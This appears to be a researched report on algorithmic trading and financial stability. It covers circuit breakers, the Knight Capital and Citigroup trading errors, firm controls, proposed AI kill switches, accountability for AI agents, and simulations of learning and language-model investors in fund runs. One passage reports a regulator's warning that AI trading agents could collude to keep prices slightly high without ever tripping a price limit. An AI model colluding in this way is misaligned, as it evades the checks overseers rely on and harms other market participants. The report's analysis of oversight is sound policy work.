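In these five cases, the economic damage follows leverage, short-term funding and losses at lenders much more closely than it follows the amount of automation. Five chosen cases can't prove a general law, and in 1987 and 2022 central banks acted before anyone could see how far the damage would spread. But the cases do suggest that an algorithm's danger to the wider economy is better judged by whether its errors, or the sales it requires, can leave many lenders short of money at once than by the size or speed of a price fall.

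## Do trading halts contain the damage?

After the crash of October 1987, the Brady Commission recommended circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move too far. American exchanges adopted the first market-wide ones in 1988. Circuit breakers work fairly well against a fast fall on a stock exchange but do much less about debt, and several markets where forced selling could do serious harm have no halts.

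### The case for stopping

A halt takes effect without anyone having to notice the fall, find its cause or get permission. The five-second pause in index futures on 6 May 2010 began and ended before most people could have read the price.

A pause also gives buyers time to arrive. Suppose investors want to sell 10,000 shares at any price, and the order book holds offers to buy 2,000 at around £50 and no more until £45. Without a pause, the price falls to £45. If trading stops for five minutes and investors who had not been watching offer to buy another 9,000 shares at £49 or more, an auction can sell all 10,000 at £49. Investors still want to sell just as much, but the halt has raised d in the formula for the feedback ratio, the value of sales needed to lower the price by 1%.

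An auction also removes most of the advantage of sending an order a millisecond early, because everyone trades at the same price. During the halt, firms can look for a faulty price feed or an order with three extra zeros, and brokers can collect cash from customers before prices fall again.

### The American rules

The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
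|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. All American stock exchanges stop together, as do the markets in share options and index futures.

A second rule, which regulators introduced after the 2010 crash, sets a price band around each share. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50. A share can therefore no longer trade at one cent when the only remaining bid is a stub quote.

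Suppose heavy selling uses up every bid inside the band, and nobody takes the lowest offer to sell, at $47.50. The share enters a *limit state*, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading on every American exchange for five minutes. It collects orders during the pause and then holds an auction. If the auction price is $46, the new band runs from $43.70 to $48.30. If buyers and sellers are still too far apart on price, the exchange extends the pause and allows a wider range of auction prices.

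Because the band follows the recent average price, a sudden fall triggers a pause but a slow, steady one may not. When a price falls at a constant rate, the five-minute average lags about two and a half minutes behind it, so the share has to lose roughly 2% a minute to reach the edge of a 5% band. A share that lost 1% a minute would be down 45% after an hour without a single pause. The bands allow this deliberately, since a company's value can really fall by half in a day, but they therefore offer little protection against a slow chain of forced sales in one share.

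### Halts in Europe

European Union law requires each trading venue to be able to halt or constrain trading after a large price move, but leaves the details to the venue. There is no common equivalent of the American 7% halt. A typical exchange compares the price of each possible trade with the prices in the last trade and the last auction, and switches the share into a short auction if it is too far from either. Other venues may continue trading the share, but many traders stop when the main exchange does because they take their prices from it.

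This system can set a different limit for each share, and it doesn't stop a whole market over trouble in a few companies. But selling can move to a venue that is still open and has fewer buyers. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's markets regulator, found that prices swung less after such halts but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. So traders seemed to agree more on the price but were less willing to trade at it.

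### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

As the coronavirus spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% from the previous close on four days, triggering a market-wide trading halt each time. These were the first such halts since 1997.

| Date | Halt began | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

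Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in a 2021 report to the SEC that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. Its members ran or used the system, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but the record is consistent with it.

The March 2020 crash doesn't show that the four 15-minute trading halts limited the total loss. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and it kept falling until 23 March, when it was about a third below its February peak. Investors were reacting to a pandemic, and a short pause gave them no reason to change their minds about it.

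The more dangerous trouble that month was in US Treasury bonds, which have no market-wide trading halt. Dealers and investors trade them directly with one another and on electronic platforms. Many kinds of funds sold bonds to raise cash, and dealers couldn't absorb the sales. The Federal Reserve bought roughly $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks. The market needed a buyer with enough money, and a halt would not have supplied one.

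### 24 August 2015: 1,278 halts in one day

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, mostly the latter. The market-wide halt didn't take effect, because the S&P 500 was down only a little over 5% at its worst. But many shares had not yet opened, and the index still used their old prices, so it understated the fall.

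The pauses interfered with the trades that keep a fund's price close to the value of its assets. If a fund trades at $80 when the shares it holds were last worth $95, but some of those shares have not opened and others are paused, a dealer can't tell whether $95 is still right and can't sell those shares to hedge a purchase of the fund. Many dealers stopped trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, several times the fall in the index.

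The rules also slowed the recovery. When a fund reopened far too low, the new price band was centred on that low price, so it limited rises as well as falls. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopens at $70 and can rise by only 10% between pauses. It can go to $77, then $84.70, then $93.17, and reach $100 only on the fourth step. The three pauses take 15 minutes, and before the price recovers, anyone with a stop-loss order may sell for much less than the fund is worth. Exchanges later changed their reopening auctions so that the permitted price range widens until buy and sell orders can be matched.

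Each pause followed its rule, but hundreds of pauses in linked assets at different times caused trouble, much as trading programs that are safe when tested separately can be unstable when they run together. A market-wide halt avoids the timing problem because it stops trading in the fund and the shares it holds at once.

### China, January 2016: four days of a new rule

China's first market-wide circuit breaker took effect on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index was down 5% just after 1:10 p.m. and was down 7% within about seven minutes of reopening. On Thursday 7 January, it was down 5% about 13 minutes after the market opened. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended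 the circuit breaker that evening.

The most obvious flaw was the narrow gap between the two limits. After the first halt, investors knew that another fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. In the United States, a market that reopens after falling 7% has to fall another 13 points before trading is halted for the rest of the day.

Investors had reasons to sell besides the rule. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Shares recovered slightly on the first day without the breaker but then fell much further that month. The breaker probably sped up the selling on 4 and 7 January, but it doesn't explain the whole decline.

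### Do traders race to sell before a halt?

The *magnet effect* is the idea that a limit draws prices towards it, because people sell early in case they can't sell later. Suppose a fund needs £10 million by the evening and expects to get a price 1% better if it waits an hour. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the market will close for the day before then, which would force it to take an emergency loan costing £500,000. Waiting has an expected gain of £80,000 (0.8 × £100,000) and an expected cost of £100,000 (0.2 × £500,000), so the fund sells now. If others reason the same way, their sales might raise the chance of closure to 40%. The expected gain from waiting is then £60,000 and the expected cost £200,000, so even more patient funds have a reason to sell.

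*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) derives a similar result from a full model of a market. Investors in the model trade with one another to share risk, and some hold more shares than they would want to be stuck with if trading stopped. As the price nears the limit, they reduce their holdings while they still can. The breaker therefore lowers the share price, makes it more volatile, and raises the probability that it reaches the limit. The model isolates this harm and leaves out faulty orders and buyers who need time to arrive, so it can't show whether halts do more harm than good overall.

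The effect is hard to find in data because a price near a limit is likely to reach it anyway. If a price moves at random with no tendency to rise or fall, the chance that it touches a limit a distance x below within time t is

2 × Φ(−x / (σ√t)),

where σ is the typical size of its moves per unit of time and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. With σ at 2% an hour and one hour left, the chance is 32% from two points away and 80% from half a point away. No trader in this calculation knows that the limit exists. A magnet effect would have to show up as something beyond these numbers, and days with large falls also tend to have bad news and larger swings, which raise σ.

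Studies of single shares have had mixed results on whether prices move faster as they near a limit. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit, where panic selling would appear. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect on the Spanish exchange. In Taiwan, a share that reached its limit could not trade beyond it for the rest of the day, while in Spain reaching the limit led to an auction of about five minutes. The absence of the effect in Spain fits the arithmetic above, since a five-minute delay would rarely force the fund to take an emergency loan.

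Very few cases involve whole markets. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, the first of its two limits at the time, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index took less than 25 minutes to fall another 200 points to the second limit, which closed the market early. That looks like a magnet effect, and so does China in 2016. The working group on the March 2020 halts saw no significant sign of one. But three of those four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March the index opened below the limit, so traders had almost no time to sell in anticipation of a halt. The evidence supports the claim that a limit just below the current price is dangerous when reaching it triggers a long closure, but not the broader claim that halts usually cause the falls they are meant to stop.

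Some exchanges reduce the incentive to sell before a halt by keeping their limits secret. Xetra doesn't tell traders how wide its price ranges are, so they can't time their sales to beat a halt, though this also prevents them from planning for one.

### Where there is nothing to halt

Most currency trading takes place between banks, funds and electronic platforms in many countries, and no authority can pause all of it. A halt in one part of the market can make conditions worse in the rest. When the pound crashed in October 2016, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in sterling futures, but the currency continued to trade elsewhere. The official investigation found that some dealers' programs relied on the futures price and that the pause may have contributed to their withdrawal from the market.

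Most bond dealing also has no trading halts. Exchanges set limits on government bond futures, but those limits don't apply when a pension fund sells gilts privately to a dealer. In September 2022, no mechanism existed to stop liability-driven investment (LDI) funds from selling, and stopping them would have left them unable to raise the cash they owed. Crypto exchanges run day and night under their own rules. If one paused, customers with positions on several exchanges could lose a hedge there and still face liquidation on another.

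Bank deposits are a more serious gap because banks supply credit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies. They asked for about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank. People made those decisions themselves, using phones and online banking. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents acting legitimately for retail customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a similar concern that month from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which thought that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and leave less time to respond, even if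 every agent worked as intended.

A bank can't easily copy the trading halts that stock exchanges use. When an exchange pauses trading in a share, investors already know that the price has moved, but when a bank pauses withdrawals, its customers learn that it may not have their money. Customers of similar banks then have a reason to withdraw theirs before the same thing happens to them.

Halts also leave debts unchanged. A fund that faces a margin call must still find the cash or sell shares after a 15-minute halt. The pause may get it a better price, but it doesn't reduce the fund's leverage or extend its payment deadline. If the shares are really worth less than the debt, the fund is still insolvent however long the pause lasts.

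### Longer trading hours

The American price bands and the market-wide rule were written for the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time. That mattered less when few people traded shares outside those hours. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, an exchange designed to trade shares for 23 hours each weekday, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have also sought much longer hours.

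Unless regulators extend the national rules to overnight trading, only the limits that each venue has chosen apply to a fall at 3 a.m. Fewer traders are also awake to buy, which made the pound more fragile at night in 2016. On 5 August 2024, as Japanese shares fell 12%, an overnight venue for American shares called Blue Ocean suspended trading, and South Korean brokers cancelled large numbers of trades by customers who had believed they could sell during the night.

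Index futures already trade overnight, with their own limit that now stops them from moving more than 7% in either direction until the morning. This limit can stop futures prices from falling further while the shares themselves trade lower on a night venue. The market-wide rule measures falls from the previous afternoon's close, so a large overnight fall can trigger a halt as soon as the regular session opens, as happened on 16 March 2020.

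### A kill switch for faulty AI

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden suggested using simulations to explore whether regulators need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to restrict or halt trading across whole markets if "faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She also suggested exploring whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough and whether the agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The Bank is running the simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank in a project called Logos, in which AI agents act as portfolio managers.

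Press accounts made the idea sound more advanced than the speech did. CNA listed kill switches among measures under consideration, and Computer Weekly put them in its headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The speech does not specify what would trigger a switch, who could pull it or which markets it would cover. Computer Weekly also reports that in January a committee of MPs accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, which may partly explain the interest. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

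If a fall in prices triggers the switch, it is an ordinary circuit breaker, and its rules need not mention AI. The advantage is that nobody has to work out what caused the fall, but the switch would miss some of the harm. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee warned in November that trading agents could collude. Agents that kept prices slightly too high would never trigger a price limit.

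To halt trading because of faulty AI, someone has to detect the fault while the market is falling. American officials took almost five months to publish their account of the 2010 crash and nine months to publish one of the 2014 jump in Treasury prices, which found no single cause. An automatic detector would be faster but would often be wrong. Suppose faulty models cause a meltdown once in ten years, or one trading day in about 2,500, and a detector catches 95% of these but also gives a false alarm on one ordinary day in 250. Over ten years, it would halt trading about ten times by mistake and at most once correctly.

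Stopping only AI trading would require knowing which orders come from AI systems. EU rules already make firms record which algorithm was responsible for an order, but the record doesn't show whether it is a ten-line rule or a learning system. Identifying the source is harder when AI agents act for customers. Business Quarter notes that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Stopping only the AI systems could also remove buyers from the market. If they supplied half the offers to buy and were not the ones selling, turning them off would have the same effect as half the market makers leaving.

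It is equally unclear who should decide. An exchange can stop its own market instantly but sees only part of a firm's trading. A central bank sees more of the system but doesn't operate the exchanges, and neither can stop a dealer in another country. American law already has a manual version of the switch. The SEC can suspend all trading on a stock exchange for up to 90 days, but only after it notifies the president and he says he does not object. This is a reasonable check on such a large power, but the process is far too slow to stop a crash that lasts five minutes.

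A sudden halt can also leave firms with half-finished trades. Suppose a program buys £50 million of shares for a client and is about to sell £50 million of futures as a hedge when a kill switch cancels its orders. If prices fall another 3% before anyone can trade, the firm loses £1.5 million on a position it meant to hedge. Options dealers have a similar problem, even if they were fully hedged when trading stopped. After a 5% fall, a dealer might need to sell another £20 million of shares to stay hedged. If it can't, a further 5% fall costs it about £1 million. If many firms took such losses, they could reach their risk limits and be forced to sell more when trading resumes.

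A workable switch would therefore need rules for hedges, such as letting firms finish trades that reduce their risk. But a fund that sells to cut its losses is also reducing its risk, and the switch is supposed to stop such sales. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as agents receive more authority. It still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, so there is some time to test designs. On stock exchanges, a halt that stops everyone at a known price does most of what an AI switch could do, and no one has to diagnose the cause first. The larger gap is in currencies, bonds and deposits, where no switch exists yet.

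## Can people still oversee decisions made at machine speed?

A market-wide halt takes effect only after prices have moved a long way, but each firm can stop its own algorithms sooner. People at the firm can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch a program as it runs and stop it if something looks wrong, or set limits in advance for software to enforce. When a program makes thousands of decisions a second, only the limits act fast enough to prevent a large loss. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 both had limits, but gaps in them let very large errors through.

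### What each kind of oversight can do

Human approval works when decisions are slow and few. A treasurer who must approve any transfer above £100,000 has time to phone the supplier first. But checking the 4 million trades in Knight's accident at five seconds each would take one person about 230 days without a break.

Firms often compromise by having a person approve the whole order while a program executes it in pieces. The person can catch a mistake in the order, but not in how the program executes it. This approval also doesn't exempt a firm from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, counts trading as algorithmic if a program sets the price, timing or size of an order, even if a trader must authorise the order before it goes out.

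When a person monitors a trading program, the damage from a fault is roughly the program's pace multiplied by the time the person takes to stop it. Suppose a faulty program buys £2 million of shares a second. If a supervisor notices after 20 seconds and needs another 40 to find the right control, the firm owns £120 million of shares it didn't want. A £10 million limit that software checks before each order would stop the program after five seconds. Monitoring is still useful for trouble that builds over minutes or hours, and for faults that nobody thought to write a limit for.

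Limits set in advance work at any speed because people have already made the judgement, but someone has to foresee what could go wrong. A limit that is too tight blocks genuine trades, which gives firms a reason to loosen it, and one that is too loose may never take effect.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated its order router for it. The router was a program that split customers' orders into pieces and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

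The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out pieces of an order until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The 2012 update was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the update, and Knight had no procedure that required a colleague to check.

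From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before the market opened.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept trading after each order was complete because its counter no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A person who checked the customer orders beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

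Senior staff saw large positions building at the opening. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when volume was high. The positions appeared in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the router. Since the unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a connected limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

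Staff instead tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made Power Peg active on those servers too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended stock holdings and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions. It lost over $460 million, and its parent company merged with a competitor, GETCO, less than a year later. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have and some got worse ones, but the failure did not spread to other firms.

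### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup's London broker, the programs mostly worked as designed, but they carried out a mistaken order. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit of the index cost about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

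The trader did check the total. But a price feed was unavailable, so the system had used −1 as the price. As a result, the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once without reading the full list. A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

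| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading program | $189 billion |
| Not suspended during trading | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The trading program was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so it sold only about $100 million a minute. Even so, within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close.

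The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. The team covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts about very large orders, and spent part of that time calling other desks to ask why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team's first email came 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. The trader found the error at 9:07, 11 minutes after sending the order, because a risk screen showed a large and growing bet on falling prices instead of a bet on rising ones. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two British regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

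### Why Knight lost so much more

Speed explains only part of the difference. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute, one and a half times Citigroup's pace, but they grew for more than three times as long.

The Citigroup trader knew what the position should have been, so a single wrong number revealed the mistake. Knight's staff had no expected position to compare against, because nobody had decided to make those trades, and the account that held them also held positions from other sources. The staff searched for the cause while the losses mounted, although they could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. Disconnecting it would have interrupted customers' genuine orders, so the decision was hard to improvise. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

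Human approval would have done little to help Knight, because the orders that a person could have reviewed were correct. Knight needed a limit on what its router could do after approval. Citigroup already had human approval, but the trader confirmed the mistaken order twice. The bank needed a firmer limit on what one person could approve.

### Why people click through warnings

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it against other evidence, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the computer has given no warning. Flight-simulator experiments have found both errors among people using a mostly reliable automatic aid. The Citigroup trader's reliance on the figure −58,000,000 fits the first pattern, since the correct value was on the same screen.

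The overridden warnings are closer to the opposite problem, because they were correct and the trader ignored them. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders could easily "click through" Citigroup's pop-ups. Suppose a trader sees 500 pop-ups a year and two of them matter. Dismissing them all unread would be the right choice 99.6% of the time, and the trader would finish work sooner. Adding more warnings can therefore make each one less effective.

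An earlier incident at the same firm shows how people can respond to an alert and still make a mistake. In May 2018 a desk tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares in one closing auction, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the alert for the purchase, split that order in two and resubmitted 2 million shares with no price limit. They didn't see the alert for the sale until the auction had closed, partly because the software didn't link related orders or rank alerts by size. The lone purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

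Regulators investigated these cases because oversight had failed, so the cases show how people miss errors but not how often people catch them. They also involve conventional trading software rather than AI agents.

ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. How much this helps depends on which details they have to enter. At Citigroup, typing 58 million into the quantity field again would have repeated the error, but entering the expected dollar value would have exposed it, because the software could have compared $58 million with the order's actual value of $444 billion.

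### The controls that firms must have

The American market-access rule took full effect in November 2011, eight months before Knight's accident. It requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset limit on credit or capital, orders with the wrong price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

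EU rules require five kinds of check before an order leaves the firm: a permitted price range, a maximum value, a maximum quantity, a cap on the number of messages and a limit on repeated automatic trades. Firms must also test their systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, and firms need a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders. Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), the Citigroup case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its version of the rules.

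After the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which coincided with Citigroup's sales, ESMA reviewed how firms apply the checks. It found that most firms had them, but their methods varied and were not always robust. In February 2026, ESMA followed up with a non-binding briefing on what national supervisors should look for.

It says that hard blocks are compulsory and that a limit a trader can override doesn't count as one. Firms should retest an algorithm after any material change, including retraining a machine-learning component, and watch for small adjustments that add up to a large one. If an outside supplier runs the algorithm, the firm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. When setting limits, firms should also consider the risks of trading signals that come from AI, because a conventional program may act on them without human intervention. The EU's AI Act currently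 adds little, because it doesn't class AI-based trading as high-risk.

| Control | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 | Many firms selling at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person checks new code | Could have found the missed server | No effect | No effect |
| Software compares the pieces with the original order | Would have stopped the extra trades | No effect: the pieces matched the mistaken order | No effect |
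| Hard limit on the total value of an order | Unlikely to help: the customers' orders were correct | Would have stopped the whole basket | Works only if someone sets it with other firms in mind |
| Firm-wide limit that blocks orders | Would have stopped trading early | Would have helped if low enough | Each firm may stay within its own limit |
| Kill switch | Would have cut the loss if staff had used it quickly | The trader's cancellation did much the same after 14 minutes | Stops one firm, and may remove a buyer |

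When a firm splits an order into pieces, ESMA expects it to compare their running total with the original order, to prevent loops like Knight's. The main control missing from Citigroup's London desk was a hard limit on the size of the whole basket. The bank's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. That limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it would have let through one almost 70 times as large as the trader intended.

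Limits also go out of date. In March 2020, as the pandemic made prices swing more, Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending trading in a share from a 5% price move to 15%. No one reviewed the change until after the 2022 error. The 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

Firms tend to fix the error that just occurred without guarding against others of the same type. In October 2011 a Knight desk used data from a disaster drill to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

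### Limits that work one firm at a time

All these controls compare a firm's orders with the firm's own instructions, money or limits. Suppose 20 firms each allow a program to sell at most £50 million of shares an hour, and buyers can absorb £400 million an hour before the price drops sharply. One firm selling at its limit uses an eighth of that capacity. If a fall in prices makes all 20 sell at their limits, they sell £1 billion an hour, two and a half times what buyers can absorb, without setting off an alarm at any firm.

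The large sale on 6 May 2010 would have passed ESMA's check of an order's pieces against the original order, because the program sold exactly what its user had asked for. A maximum order value would have stopped the sale only if the fund company had set the limit below $4.1 billion, and the company wanted to make that sale.

Testing has the same gap. Showing that a firm's computers can process twice its record volume doesn't show how the market will respond to its orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that even within Citigroup, staff had tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them.

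ESMA comes closest to addressing the wider problem when it suggests that firms measure how their orders move prices during the day and adjust their limits accordingly. A selling program would then slow down as buyers became scarce, which might have helped in 2010. But market makers who adjusted their limits this way would cut their offers to buy when prices fell, as value-at-risk limits already make them do. The measurement also can't separate a firm's own effect on prices from that of other firms selling at the same time.

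Breeden similarly argued in her June 2026 speech that, for financial stability, authorities must now ask both whether firms can use models well and whether the system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour. No firm can answer the second question from its own records.

### Who answers for an agent's decisions?

Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for all the actions of AI agents "is unlikely to be realistic", and that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents. Seers (2026) of Reuters described the speech as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. Seers also reported that the FSB, which consulted on its sound practices for AI that month, considers agents a distinct challenge to human oversight.

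Regulators still want a named person to be responsible. In October 2026 the FCA published good-practice guidance that creates no new obligations, as summarised by the legal publisher Mondaq (2026). The FCA considers it good practice for individual senior managers to be accountable for AI in their part of the business and responsible for its risks from the design stage. They needn't master the technical detail, but they must understand enough to challenge their staff's proposals. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, requires firms to supervise AI-enabled dealings with clients as rigorously as any others, according to Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

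These positions are compatible if the manager is accountable for the limits and the design rather than for each action. The FCA's guidance suggests this approach by warning firms not to rely too heavily on a person stepping in to prevent bad outcomes. If that person has to step in, the firm should consider whether the model or its use needs to change.

Limits of this kind can also come from outside the firm. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests registering the accounts that agents control and capping the value or number of their payments. Payment companies could also cut off an agent's access, which would act as a kill switch. Neither the caps nor the kill switch would depend on the agent's owner noticing a problem. But a cap on each account does little to control what a million agents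 do together, and an agent that loses access halfway through a series of payments may leave some bills unpaid.

Accountability gives managers a reason to pay for good controls, but its record is mixed. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, five months before the accident, after eight senior employees had signed their own. All of them believed the firm complied. The certificate referred only to "processes" for complying with the rule, and the chief executive didn't notice the mistake. At Citigroup, supervisors and the firm's own risk and compliance teams repeatedly pointed out weak trading controls in the four years before the error. The firm fixed most of these problems, but its London desk still had no hard limit on the size of a basket.

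Accountability is weakest when many firms cause a market fall together. If 20 firms' agents sell at once and each stays within its limits, every responsible manager can show that their own firm's controls worked. None could see the other 19 firms' orders, and none had the authority to stop them.

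## Do learning algorithms and AI agents raise or lower the risk?

The crashes on record mostly involved fixed rules and conventional trading software. Nearly all the evidence on learning programs and agents built on language models comes from simulations. In some simulations, these programs copy other traders less than people do and keep prices closer to fair value, but in others, hundreds of them make the same mistake at once.

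### Fund investors that learn from their losses

*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, uses two kinds of program in place of the human investors in a standard model of a fund run. In this model, the fund holds assets that lose value if it has to sell them early. Investors who leave are paid in full, and those who stay bear the cost.

Suppose 100 investors each have £1 in a fund that can sell assets early only at a 20% discount. If 50 of them leave, the fund must sell assets worth £62.50 to raise £50. That leaves £37.50 for the other 50, or 75p each. If the remaining assets then grow by 20%, each investor who stayed gets 90p, compared with £1.20 if nobody had left. Staying is the better choice only if fewer than 40% of the others leave, so each investor has to guess what the rest will do. If enough investors share the same guess, whether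 that most will leave or that most will stay, it can come true.

The first kind of program used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a score, Q, for each action in each situation, which estimates what that action pays. After each attempt it updates the score:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. If an action affects later choices, the reward also includes a discounted estimate of the rewards from those choices. The program usually takes the action with the highest score and occasionally tries another. The second kind of program was a language model, which reasoned through the decision instead of learning from repeated attempts.

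In the simplest version, every investor knew the condition of the fund's assets, and the assets could not default. Both the Q-learners and the language models left the fund when its assets were weak and stayed when they were strong. In the middle range, where theory allows either outcome, the Q-learners settled on a sharp cut-off and acted together. The language models made different predictions about one another despite having identical prompts, so some left and others stayed.

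Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. An investor who cares only about average returns should behave as before, and the language models did. But the Q-learners began to leave even when the assets were strong and staying would have paid more. The explanation is the "hot stove effect", in which someone avoids similar situations after a bad experience and so never learns that most are harmless.

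A small example shows why this happens. Suppose leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 four times in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.2. With α at 0.2, a program that has correctly scored staying at 1.2 cuts the score to 0.96 after one default. Because that is below 1, the program starts to leave, and it then rarely stays long enough to correct the score. A program that overrates staying keeps staying, so its later results correct the error. In a fund, the low score also becomes partly accurate, because each departure reduces what the others can earn by staying.

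The results changed again when each investor saw only a noisy private estimate of the fund's condition. The language models now acted more alike, leaving when their estimates fell below a cut-off close to the one theory predicts, because the estimates gave them a common basis for guessing what others would do. The Q-learners settled into a stable but wasteful pattern in which some always left.

The model has one fund and no market in which prices respond to trades, and its Q-learners are much simpler than a trading firm's systems. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the type of program from the effect of its experience. A language-model agent that kept a record of its past losses might become as cautious as the Q-learners.

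### Language models in a herding experiment

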